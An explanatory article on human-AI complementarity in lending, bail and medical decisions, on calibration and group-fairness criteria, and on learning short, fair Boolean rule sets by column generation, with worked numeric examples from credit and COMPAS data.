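# Fair and interpretable decision rules that complement human judgement, and how human-AI complementarity is evaluated

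## What it means for a model to complement a person

In lending, bail and medicine, people often make decisions with the help of a statistical model. The model turns the recorded facts of a case into a score or a recommendation, and a loan officer, judge or doctor adds whatever else they know. Researchers who study human-AI complementarity want to know when the two together make fewer errors than the better of them alone, and how to build the model and divide the work to achieve this. Because the decisions affect people, researchers usually also want the person using the model to be able to check it, and the errors not to fall mostly on one group.

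### Three ways to divide a decision

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that has twice changed how it decides on loan applications. From 2016 to 2020, loan officers judged every application themselves. From 2021 to mid-2023, a machine-learning model decided every application without loan officers, which is known as full automation. Since then, the model has used the application and more than 20,000 other variables to recommend whether to approve the loan, and its amount, interest rate and length. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

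Under the current arrangement, called advice, the model recommends a decision and the officer makes every final decision. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. The company could instead have chosen deferral (also called routing, triage or hybridisation), in which the model decides some applications itself and hands the rest to an officer. Under advice, the officer spends half an hour on every applicant and can correct the model's mistakes, but can also override correct recommendations. Under deferral, the officer spends time only on selected applications, and nobody catches the model's mistakes on the others.

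The company brought its officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer offset a high risk by charging more. Chen and colleagues calculate that the officers' decisions in 2024 earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the recommendations. The second figure is an estimate that assumes borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the recommended terms, since nobody can observe how they would have behaved on terms they never got. Although the officers' average was higher, their changes made the result worse on about 43% of the loans.

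### Why the two make different mistakes

The half-hour meeting gives officers information that isn't in any database. They noted whether relatives would support the borrower, how the borrower explained a lawsuit or an unusual change in cash flow, and who had recommended the borrower. When officers recorded such information, their decisions tended to improve on the model's by a larger margin, though the effect was small.

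*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "information asymmetry" for cases where a person and a model have different information. A model that reads X-rays has only the pixels, while the radiologist can talk to the patient and open the medical record. In one of the paper's experiments, a model estimated house prices from a table of figures, and the participants also had a photograph of the house. The model can also have information that the person lacks, as when a driving-assistance system uses laser measurements that the driver doesn't have.

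*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) retells the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example. A model may predict cinema attendance well on average, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg can make a better prediction for that person. This knowledge helps only if the model doesn't already include it. An officer who marks an applicant down for a missed payment, when the model has already lowered the score for it, counts the same payment twice.

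Researchers can test whether experts know such extra facts. Emergency physicians use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, computed from nine inputs, to judge which patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding need hospital treatment. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) examines patients whose records are identical. No algorithm that reads only those records can tell these patients apart, so if physicians can, they must be using other information. The evidence suggests that they do. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), which developed a formal test for this, reached the same conclusion about the same decision. It treats a positive result as a necessary condition for complementarity, but the final decision must also incorporate the physician's knowledge without losing what the score does well.

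A score is good at weighing the recorded facts the same way every time. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes earlier findings that people's judgements become less consistent as the number of cues grows. A 2022 study of another Chinese small-business lender, summarised by Chen and colleagues, found that officers used fewer of the recorded facts than a machine-learning model did and relied too heavily on the striking ones. Hemmer and colleagues call such differences in how people and models process the same information capability asymmetry.

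*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) reports that Meehl concluded statistical prediction would never be worse than an expert's judgement. He was comparing the two on the same fixed data, for questions with a small number of possible outcomes, so his conclusion doesn't conflict with the broken-leg example. The physicians, by contrast, had information beyond the nine inputs. In lending, then, an officer's contribution is likely to come mainly from information outside the file.

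### Complementarity and the four-cell table

Complementarity means that the person and the model together make fewer errors than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as L(pair) < min{L(person), L(model)}, where L is the error on the same set of cases. Some papers call it synergy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) distinguishes it from human augmentation, a weaker condition in which the pair outperforms the person alone.

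A model's advice can improve a person's decisions even when the pair does worse than the model alone. Suppose an officer is right on 72% of applications alone and 74% with a model's advice, while the model alone is right on 75%. The advice has helped the officer, but the lender would make fewer errors using only the model. This is roughly the usual pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, find that in experiments with generative AI the pair on average does better than the unaided person but worse than the better of the person and the model working alone. In the Zhejiang figures, advised officers made more profit than the model, but the same officers were not measured working without advice, so we can't tell whether the pair outperformed both.

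In an example with invented numbers, a loan officer and a model independently decide the same 1,000 past loan applications, whose outcomes are known. A record of both sets of decisions can be used to estimate how much the pair could gain by working together.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| **Model wrong** | 120 | 130 | 250 |
| **Total** | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

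The model's accuracy is 75% and the officer's is 72%. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use "opportunity" for the share of cases that only the person gets right, here 12%, and "risk" for the share that only the model gets right, here 15%. The oracle ceiling is the accuracy of an imaginary chooser who always picks whichever of the two is right. That chooser would fail only on the 130 cases that both got wrong, so the ceiling is 600 + 150 + 120 = 870 correct cases, or 87%.

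The ceiling of 87 is 12 points above the model's accuracy of 75 and 15 points above the officer's accuracy of 72. The first gap equals the opportunity and the second equals the risk. Complementarity is the gain over the more accurate of the two, so the largest possible gain is the smaller gap, here 12 points.

The two accuracies alone would not have shown this. If they stayed at 75% and 72% but the errors overlapped more, so that both were right on 700 cases, only the model on 50, only the officer on 20, and neither on 230, the largest possible gain would shrink to 2 points. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions that this overlap must meet for collaboration to help, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real forecasting tasks. The possible gain was larger when Shi and colleagues had people and a model judge 3,957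 items, most of them about the safety of AI systems. The model was right on 65.3%, and panels of human raters were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong, so the highest accuracy possible from combining them was 78.0%.

Actual accuracy may fall short of this ceiling, depending on which cases the officer decides. The model alone makes 750 correct decisions in the first table. When the officer decides a case instead, each case from the cell of 120 adds a correct decision, each from the cell of 150 removes one, and the remaining 730 change nothing. If the lender picks 200 cases at random for the officer, about 24 come from the first cell and 30 from the second, so accuracy falls from 75% to 74.4%.

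Knowing that the two disagree does not help much either. They disagree on 270 applications, and the officer is right on 120 of those, or 44%, so a lender who knows nothing else should keep the model's answer. To gain any of the 12 points, the lender needs a way to pick out the cases where the officer is right, either the officer's own sense of when to override or a rule that routes cases to the officer. Imperfect selection can still achieve complementarity. If the officer overrides 100 recommendations, 70 of them rightly and 30 wrongly, the pair reaches 790 correct decisions and captures a third of the possible gain.

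Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment with loan officers, describes much the same thing in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Officers improved on an already highly accurate algorithm through a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections, but excessive disagreement made decisions worse. When officers could see which factors drove a recommendation, they did not disagree much more often, but they chose their overrides better.

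The ceiling also assumes that the final answer is one of the two original answers. Someone who values a house at 400,000 and sees a model's estimate of 300,000 might settle on 350,000 and be closer to the truth than either. Hemmer and colleagues count such gains separately. These gains are harder to achieve in a yes-or-no loan decision, because the officer would have to abandon a wrong answer that the model also gave.

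### Interpretability and calibration

To avoid counting a missed payment twice, an officer has to know whether the model already counted it, which is one reason to want an interpretable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines such a model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. The definition is deliberately loose, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that no all-purpose definition can exist.

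For a loan officer, the most useful form of interpretability is probably what *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls simulatability: a person can look over the whole model at once and work out its output for a given case. A short rule set is simulatable. A rule set is a classifier that outputs "yes" when a case meets all the conditions of at least one of its rules. For example, a rule set might approve a loan if the business has traded for three years and the owner has missed no payment in the past twelve months, or if a guarantor has signed and total debt is below a third of yearly income. The officer can apply these rules by hand and see that they don't use the applicant's explanation of a lawsuit.

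A different approach keeps a model that people can't interpret and adds a second model to explain its outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* argues against this for high-stakes decisions. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation matches what the model computes, whereas a separate explanation may not.

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, so the officer needs to know what the number means. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the cases it gives a probability of 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require calibration within each group separately. If 80% of men and 60% of women given a 70% chance of repayment repaid their loans, an officer would have a reason to treat a man and a woman with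 the same score differently.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 60% of all applicants repay, a model that assigns everyone a 60% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for telling applicants apart or for choosing which cases to hand to the officer.

### Fairness between groups

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes two definitions of fairness that concern who bears the errors, whereas calibration concerns what a score means. In lending, equality of opportunity requires that applicants who would repay (the positive cases) have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. Equalised odds also requires the false-alarm rate, here the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, to be the same in every group.

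Hardt and colleagues proposed these criteria in place of a simpler one, equal approval rates. A lender could equalize approval rates by approving creditworthy applicants in one group and carelessly picking the same share of applicants in the other. Requiring equal rates would also rule out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates.

A model generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups when the groups' base rates, the shares that are truly positive, differ. For example, a lender might assess two groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 50% and 30%. If it misses the same share of good applicants in both groups, and 80% of approved applicants in each group repay, then it must wrongly approve a larger share of the bad applicants in the first group than in the second.

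| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay, but refused | 100 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| Approved | 500 | 300 |
| Approved and would repay | 400 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Would default, but approved | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 700 (8.6%) |

The false-alarm rates are 20% and 8.6%, and no model can close the gap without changing the other figures. If group B's rate rose to 20%, the model would approve 140 defaulters along with the 240 good applicants, and only 63% of the group's approved applicants would repay.

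In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved the general version of this and applied it to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In her Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed, and defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, the error rates had to differ. Kleinberg and colleagues proved the matching result for probabilities, which holds unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

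*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a designer can have both calibration and equal error rates by imposing calibration on the score and equal error rates on the decisions made from it. Otherwise someone has to choose which criterion to prioritise, and the choice depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most in a screening test that only triggers a second look. In a detention decision, a false alarm means jailing a person who would not have offended, while a doctor who reads a clinical score needs calibration most.

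When an officer makes the final decision, these definitions apply to what the officer decides, so the pair may not meet them even if the model does on its own. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a gain in overall accuracy can hide groups for which the pair does worse. For example, if the officer who made 70 good overrides and 30 bad ones made all the good ones for applicants from one group and all the bad ones for applicants from another, the pair would still beat the model overall, but the second group would have been better off with the model alone.

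## Learning short rules with fairness constraints

A loan officer can apply a short rule set by hand, but finding a good one requires searching a vast number of candidate rules. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2021) treats this search as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to make the fewest errors on past cases within a limit on the rule set's length and an optional limit on how much the errors may differ between groups. The method builds on *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018), which did not include fairness limits.

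### Conditions, rules and a length budget

The researchers first convert every column into yes-or-no conditions, which the method requires. A categorical column, such as type of business, gives two conditions for each category ("is a restaurant" and "is not a restaurant"). For a numerical column, such as years of trading, they set nine thresholds that split the applicants into ten equal groups, and each threshold gives two conditions ("more than three years" and "three years or less"). Twenty numerical columns therefore produce 360 conditions. A rule can combine any of these, so there are 2^360 − 1 possible rules, though many contradict themselves or repeat one another.

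To choose among candidate rules, Lawless and colleagues write an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. In lending, call the applicants who would repay "good" and those who would default "bad". For each candidate rule k, let wₖ be 1 if the rule goes into the set and 0 if it doesn't, and let nₖ be the number of bad applicants who meet all its conditions. For each good applicant i, let mᵢ be 1 if no chosen rule approves that applicant. The program is then:

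minimise Σ mᵢ + Σ nₖwₖ

subject to mᵢ + Σ wₖ (over the rules that applicant i meets) ≥ 1, for every good applicant i

and Σ cₖwₖ ≤ C

The first constraint makes mᵢ equal 1 whenever no chosen rule approves applicant i. In the second, cₖ is the complexity of rule k, which is 1 plus its number of conditions. C is the designer's limit on the total complexity of the chosen rules. A rule with two conditions has complexity 3, so a limit of 6 allows two such rules.

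### Hamming loss as a stand-in for errors

The first sum in the objective counts the good applicants whom the rule set misses. The second counts each bad applicant whom it approves once for every chosen rule the applicant meets. This way of counting is called Hamming loss. Counting each bad applicant only once would need an extra unknown for every bad applicant and constraints to link it to the rules. Under Hamming loss, each rule has a fixed penalty, nₖ.

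Minimising Hamming loss can be much faster than minimising true errors. In *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, an earlier version of the work with fairness constraints, Günlük and Lawless (2021) tried both objectives with the same candidate rules. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from American census records, minimising Hamming loss took about 31 seconds and minimising true errors took 573. The resulting rule sets were about equally accurate on new cases, at 81.4% and 80.8%.

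In theory, choosing rules by Hamming loss instead of by the number of errors can work very badly. Suppose there are 15 good applicants, 2 bad ones and 15 candidate rules, each of which approves a different good applicant along with both bad ones. Using all 15 rules gives only 2 errors. But each rule adds 2 to the Hamming loss for the bad applicants and removes only 1 for the good one, so the loss is lowest with an empty rule set, which refuses everyone and makes 15 errors. Lawless and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that the ratio between the two error counts can be arbitrarily large.

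A tight budget makes this failure much less severe. If the budget allows at most two rules, no bad applicant can count more than twice, so the rule set with the lowest Hamming loss makes at most twice as many errors as the best rule set within the budget. The researchers also keep the other rule sets that the solver finds along the way, and return the one with the fewest true errors on the training data.

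### The pricing problem

No computer can list 2^360 rules. Column generation avoids listing them all by starting with a small pool of rules, which can come from quickly trained decision trees, and adding only rules that would improve the result. The method gets its name because each candidate rule is a column in the table of constraints.

The solver first works on an easier version of the problem in which it may choose fractions of rules. The solution to this version comes with a price for each constraint. The price μᵢ of a good applicant is 1 if no rule in the current solution approves that applicant, and 0 if the applicant has more approval than the constraint requires. The price λ of the budget is the amount by which the loss would fall if the budget grew by one unit. Together they give what a new rule would add to the loss, its reduced cost:

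nₖ + λcₖ − Σ μᵢ (over the good applicants who meet rule k)

For example, a rule with two conditions might approve 3 bad applicants, 5 good applicants whom no rule yet approves, and 10 good applicants with a dual value of 0. If λ is 0.5, the rule's reduced cost is 3 + 0.5 × 3 − 5 = −0.5, which the last 10 applicants don't affect. Because the reduced cost is negative, adding the rule to the pool can lower the loss.

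The pricing problem is a second integer program that finds the rule with the lowest reduced cost by choosing which conditions to put in it. After adding the new rule, the solver recalculates the dual values and searches again, until no rule has a negative reduced cost or time runs out. It then returns to the original program, in which each rule is either selected or not, and picks the best set from the pool.

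If the search runs to completion, solving the easier version also gives a lower bound on the loss of any rule set within the budget. On a small dataset about blood donors, Lawless and colleagues used this bound to show that their rule set was within 0.7% of the best possible at a budget of 15. They couldn't do this for larger datasets, where they limited each pricing problem to 45 seconds and the whole search to 5 minutes, and used a sample of the cases to look for new rules.

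### A two-rule credit model and 16 datasets

FICO, a company best known for its American credit scores, held a competition for interpretable models in 2018. A rule set from this method won. It predicts that an applicant is a good risk if either of these rules holds:

- The applicant has at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and revolving balances of no more than 63% of the credit limit.
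- The applicant has at most 22 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 76, and revolving balances of no more than 78% of the credit limit.

A higher risk estimate is better, so applicants with fewer accounts need a better estimate but may carry somewhat more debt. The whole model uses 8 units of budget, and anyone can check it for odd results. For example, an applicant with 22 satisfactory accounts, an estimate of 80 and balances at 70% of the limit passes the second rule. If the same applicant gains one more satisfactory account, the second rule no longer applies, and the applicant fails the first because of the debt. A lender would probably not want to refuse someone for having an extra satisfactory account, and an officer could notice the problem by reading the model's six conditions.

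Lawless and colleagues tested the method on 16 datasets, mostly against other ways of learning rules. In the first comparison, they varied the length of the rule sets and measured accuracy on new cases. Their method gave the best trade-off between accuracy and length on 8 of the 16 datasets, while each of three other rule-set methods was best or tied for best on only one or two. Dash and colleagues had earlier reported 7 out of 15 for the version without fairness constraints.

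The second comparison uses the length (the number of rules plus the total number of conditions) that gave the best accuracy. The table shows five of the 16 datasets. RIPPER is an older rule learner that aims for accuracy. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, here 100, so nobody can apply it by hand.

| Dataset | Column generation: accuracy (length) | RIPPER: accuracy (length) | Random forest: accuracy |
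|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 71.7% (13) | 71.8% (88) | 73.1% |
| Bank marketing | 90.0% (10) | 89.9% (56) | 88.7% |
| Heart disease | 78.9% (11) | 79.3% (16) | 82.5% |
| Adult income | 83.5% (88) | 83.6% (133) | 84.7% |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 85.3% (93) | 84.5% (177) | 86.6% |

The random forest was more accurate on 11 of the 16 datasets, by at most 3.6 percentage points. Readable rules therefore lose little accuracy on these datasets, but they aren't always short. A length of 88 could mean 22 rules with three conditions each, too many for an officer to keep in mind during a half-hour meeting. On the FICO data, by contrast, the method matched RIPPER with a rule set less than a sixth as long.

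### Limiting the gap between groups

Exact equality of opportunity, with the same share of good applicants missed in every group, is rarely achievable on real data, so Lawless and colleagues let the designer choose a tolerance ε. For groups A and B, with G_A and G_B good applicants, they add this constraint and its mirror image with the groups swapped:

(1/G_A) Σ mᵢ (over good applicants in A) − (1/G_B) Σ mᵢ (over good applicants in B) ≤ ε

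The group sizes are fixed numbers, so the constraint is linear and fits easily into the program. It does create a loophole. Without fairness constraints, the solver has no reason to set mᵢ to 1 for an applicant whom a rule approves, because that would only add to the loss. With them, it could narrow the gap on paper by recording approved applicants from the favoured group as missed. The researchers close the loophole with one more constraint for each good applicant:

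C·mᵢ + 2 Σ wₖ (over the rules that applicant i meets) ≤ C

If mᵢ is 1, the left side already equals C, so no chosen rule can approve the applicant. If mᵢ is 0, the constraint has no effect, because every rule uses at least 2 units of the budget, so at most C/2 rules can be chosen.

An invented example shows how the fairness constraint changes which rules are chosen. Groups A and B each have 10 good and 10 bad applicants. Each of the three candidate rules has two conditions, so its complexity is 3, and the total complexity of the chosen rules can be at most 6.

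| | Good in A approved | Good in B approved | Bad in A approved | Bad in B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule 1** | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rule 2** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rule 3** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

One bad applicant in group B meets both rule 1 and rule 3, and every other applicant meets at most one rule. Without a fairness constraint, the best choice is rules 1 and 2. They miss no good applicants in group A and 6 in group B, and they approve 2 bad applicants, for a loss of 8. The share of good applicants missed differs between the groups by 60 percentage points.

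Suppose the designer allows a gap of at most 10 points. The only choice within the budget, apart from refusing everyone, is rules 1 and 3, which miss 2 good applicants in each group. The Hamming loss is 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, but the rules make only 9 errors, because the loss counts one bad applicant twice. The number of correct decisions falls from 32 out of 40 to 31. Four more good applicants in group B get loans, and two in group A lose theirs.

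With a budget of 9, the lender could use all three rules. Compared with using only rules 1 and 3, the two applicants in group A would get their loans again and nothing would change for anyone else. But the gap would be 20 points, which violates the fairness constraint. A limit on the gap alone can exclude a rule set that is better for one group and no worse for the other, which is a reason to look at each group's error rate as well as the difference.

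### The proxy for false alarms

For equalised odds, the program must also limit the gap in false alarms between the groups. Counting false alarms exactly would bring back the unknowns that Hamming loss avoids, so Lawless and colleagues again use a stand-in, limiting the difference between the groups in the average number of chosen rules that a bad applicant meets.

In the example, rules 1 and 3 approve 2 of the 10 bad applicants in group A and 3 of the 10 in group B, a true gap of 10 points. Because the stand-in counts one of group B's applicants twice, it gives a gap of 20 points. With a tolerance of 10 points, the solver would reject this rule set even though it meets the requirement.

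The stand-in can also make the opposite, more serious mistake of missing a real gap. Suppose a rule set has ten rules and each group has ten bad applicants. In group A, one bad applicant meets all ten rules and the other nine meet none. In group B, each bad applicant meets exactly one. Both groups average one rule per bad applicant, so the stand-in shows no gap, but the false-alarm rates are 10% and 100%. Lawless and colleagues prove that the true gap can be arbitrarily bad even when the stand-in stays within its limit.

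Günlük and Lawless report that in their experiments the true gap never exceeded the tolerance they had set on the training data. It sometimes did on new cases, as one would expect with any constraint that applies only to past data. Counting a finished rule set's actual false alarms is quick, so designers should do it rather than rely on the stand-in alone.

### What the constraint costs

The researchers tested the fairness constraints on three datasets. Adult has 32,561 people, grouped by gender. Default has 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, also grouped by gender, and the task is to predict who will fail to pay. COMPAS has 5,278 Black and white defendants in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend.

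Without a fairness constraint, the rule sets for COMPAS were 67.6% accurate, and the share of missed positives differed between Black and white defendants by 23.8 percentage points. The gap was 7.6 points on Adult and 1.3 on Default. Other methods, also run without a constraint, had similar or larger gaps on COMPAS. One form of logistic regression had a gap of 42.8 points and a lower accuracy of 64.6%.

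A positive case in the COMPAS data is a person who reoffends, so the 23.8 points concern reoffenders whom the model wrongly labels as low-risk. In this setting, equality of opportunity does not protect people who are labelled high-risk but would not have reoffended. A court that wants to protect them needs a limit on false positives.

Günlük and Lawless measured how accuracy and length change as the limit tightens. Their figures are all for equality of opportunity, and the accuracies are on new cases.

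| | Adult | COMPAS | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, gap up to 50 points** | 81.6% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| **Accuracy, gap up to 10 points** | 81.6% | 65.2% | 80.9% |
| **Accuracy, gap up to 2.5 points** | 80.5% | 64.4% | 80.9% |
| **Length, gap up to 50 points** | 50.5 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| **Length, gap up to 10 points** | 60.1 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| **Length, gap up to 1 point** | 59.9 | 11.2 | 11.4 |

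The tight limit lowers accuracy by 1.6 points on COMPAS and 1.1 on Adult. The drop on COMPAS is smaller than the variation in accuracy from one part of the data to another, which was more than 2 points. On Default there was hardly any gap to close, and accuracy didn't change. The rules get slightly longer as the limit tightens, by about two units on COMPAS and Default, which is roughly one extra rule with a single condition.

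Lawless and colleagues compared the rule sets with three other fair classifiers, including the method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets a different threshold for each group. When the limit was below 2.5 points, the rule sets were more accurate than all three on every dataset. With looser limits, they were still the most accurate on COMPAS and Default, but logistic regression did better on Adult. These comparisons used three much-studied datasets, so they are weak evidence about how the rule sets would perform in a particular bank or court.

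### What two sets of COMPAS rules reveal

Lawless and colleagues print one rule set for COMPAS without a fairness constraint and one with an equalised-odds tolerance of 5 points. The first has three rules and an accuracy of 67.2%, with gaps of 20 points in missed reoffenders and 22 points in false alarms. The second has two rules and an accuracy of 65.1%, and its gaps are 1 and 3.4 points. It predicts reoffending in these cases:

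- The defendant is not Black, is under 45, and has a high-risk COMPAS label.
- The defendant is Black, male and under 45, has a high-risk COMPAS label, and faces a misdemeanour charge.

The model closes the gap by relying less on the COMPAS label when the defendant is Black. Race is an explicit condition in its rules, which many legal systems would not allow. A designer can leave the protected attribute out of the rules and use it only to calculate the gap, though accuracy may then be lower.

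Reading the second rule reveals other problems. It predicts that a young Black man with a high-risk label will reoffend if his charge is a misdemeanour, but not if it is a felony. Neither rule can apply to a Black woman, so the model misses every Black woman who reoffends, although the rates for Black and white defendants as a whole are nearly equal. Black women who reoffend make up only 3% of the data, so missing them barely lowers accuracy or changes the average for Black defendants.

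The same method can treat Black women, Black men, white women and white men as four groups and limit the gap between each pair. This adds constraints, and the smallest groups may have too few cases for a reliable error rate. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) addresses overlapping groups with the same family of optimisation methods.

Lawless and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the training data can produce a noticeably different rule set, as with other rule-based models, and they leave the remedy as an open question. A lender that retrained its model every quarter might give its loan officers new rules each time, even if the accuracy had hardly changed. An officer who had learned when to override the old rules would then have to learn when to override the new ones.

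### Rule lists, trees and point scores

A rule list is an ordered chain of "if, else if, else" statements. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) explains that a rule list is a special kind of decision tree, whereas the rules in a rule set have no order. An officer reading the fourth rule in a list has to remember that it covers only people who didn't match the first three, but any rule in a rule set is sufficient by itself for a "yes".

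FairCORELS, by Aïvodji and colleagues, learns rule lists under fairness constraints. Lawless and colleagues ran its public code and got worse results than with the other methods, but they could not reproduce its published performance. Because they also developed a rival method, their comparison doesn't settle which of the two is better.

Aghaei and colleagues (2019) wrote an integer program for learning decision trees with explicit fairness constraints. It aims to find a provably optimal tree. According to Günlük and Lawless, this takes several hours, while they limited their own method to five minutes. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2022) instead used dynamic programming, which builds the best tree from the best solutions for its branches.

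Point scores give each fact a small whole number of points and compare the total with a threshold. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) includes one for the Taiwanese credit card data. A late payment adds 5 points for each of two recent months, and an earlier late payment adds 2. A university education, a high payment amount and being female also add 2 each. The model predicts default if the total is above 10. A man who was late in both recent months and has no other points scores 10 and is not predicted to default, while a woman with the same record scores 12 and is. The score was 80% accurate on new cases, and anyone who reads the table can see the bias against women.

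The simplest method needs no specialised solver. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (2017), Jung and colleagues select a few features, fit an ordinary regression, and round the weights to small whole numbers. A judge can add up the resulting checklist mentally. For bail decisions, Jung and colleagues estimated that such rules would do better than the judges and about as well as a random forest using all available features. They found similar results in 22 other domains. The method includes no fairness constraint, so a designer would have to measure the gaps between groups afterwards.

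### The argument that simplicity creates inequity

These methods assume that a rule can be both short and fair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplification itself harms disadvantaged groups. They imagine a college or a lender that ranks applicants and accepts those at the top. Applicants' true values depend only on their features, not on their group, but features with high values are less common in the disadvantaged group.

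Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a simple model as one that sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features and ignores the others, and the model assigns everyone in it the cell's average value. The leaves of a decision tree are such cells. They judge a model by its efficiency, the average true value of the people admitted, and its equity, the share of those people who come from the disadvantaged group.

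They prove that for every simple model there is a more complex one that is at least as efficient and equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. They also prove that adding group membership to a simple model that ignores it makes the model more efficient but less equitable, even though membership has no bearing on anyone's true value.

They illustrate this with a college that stops reading admissions essays. To use invented numbers, suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 60 in the advantaged group and 30 in the disadvantaged group have strong essays. An applicant with a strong essay is worth 10, one with a weak essay is worth 4, and the college has 90 places.

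| How the college ranks applicants | Average value admitted | Share from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and group | 6.7 | 50% |
| Ignores essays, uses group | 7.6 | 0% |
| Reads only the disadvantaged group's essays, and admits the strong ones first | 7.4 | 61% |
| Reads all essays | 10.0 | 33% |

In the first row, everyone ties and the college picks at random. Once the college stops reading essays, group membership helps it predict what they would have shown, because the advantaged group averages 7.6 and the disadvantaged group 5.8. A college that wants the best students then has a reason to discriminate that it didn't have when it read every essay.

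The third row shows the improvement that the first result predicts. It beats the first row on both measures, but only by counting a strong essay in favor of applicants from the disadvantaged group and ignoring it for everyone else. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that their more complex models may use group membership in this way, and point out that some institutions already take disadvantages of geography or schooling into account. Where the law forbids this, institutions may be unable to use the better model. Using all the information, as in the last row, makes the admitted class much stronger but lowers the disadvantaged group's share from 50% to 33%.

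Their measure of equity also differs from the one that Lawless and colleagues constrain. In the first row, a strong applicant has the same chance of admission in either group, so equality of opportunity already holds. A yes-or-no rule set with several rules also falls outside the exact definition of a simple model, because its "yes" group combines several cells. The general worry still applies, since any short rule must ignore some information. A lender that drops a feature to shorten its rules should check which applicants lose a chance to show they are creditworthy.

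### Choosing among equally accurate models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare a simple model with a better one that could exist, but a lender usually chooses among many models that are about equally accurate. Researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best.

Models in such a set can differ greatly in how they treat individuals. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a case, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their errors. Two models that are each wrong about 25% of cases could therefore disagree on as many as half. Small changes in the data can produce a new set of rules partly because many different rule sets are almost as accurate as the best one. For the same reason, a lender may be able to find a fairer model with almost no loss of accuracy.

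To measure how much similarly accurate models can differ in fairness, Langlade and colleagues first find the lowest possible error on the training data. They then search for the models that most favour each group, subject to a size limit and a small margin above that error. The margin is a percentage of the difference in error between the best model and one that always predicts the more common outcome. If those two models are wrong on 18% and 22% of cases, a 10% margin allows an error of 18.4%.

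On the Taiwanese data, among point scores with up to 15 non-zero coefficients and a margin of 1%, the predicted default rate ranged from 16 percentage points higher for women to 6 percentage points higher for men. These figures compare overall rates of predicted default, ignoring who actually defaulted. Choosing among equally accurate models can therefore matter more for fairness than choosing between a simple model and a complex one.

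Shorter scores leave less room, which supports part of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's worry. With at most 9 coefficients, no score came within the 1% margin. At a margin of 10%, the range ran from 12.4 to 0.9 points more often for women. These figures are averages over five samples of 500 people, and the 0.9 figure varied so much between samples (a standard deviation of 10.8 points) that some score must have favoured women in at least one of them. Langlade and colleagues' conclusion that a score this short and this accurate inevitably disadvantages women on these data is therefore too strong.

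The effect also depends on how one measures fairness. On the Adult data, every point score with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted high incomes more often for men, even at a margin of 20%. Under equality of opportunity, however, even short scores could favour women. Langlade and colleagues suggest that this is because equality of opportunity takes the true outcomes into account, so it conflicts less with accuracy. Lawless and colleagues also found short, fair rules with little loss of accuracy under this criterion.

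The type of model also matters. Langlade and colleagues repeated the Taiwanese test with decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin. Cutting the diagrams from seven decision points to four hardly reduced the range. But each decision point can combine many features, so a diagram with four of them may be harder to apply by hand than a point score with nine coefficients.

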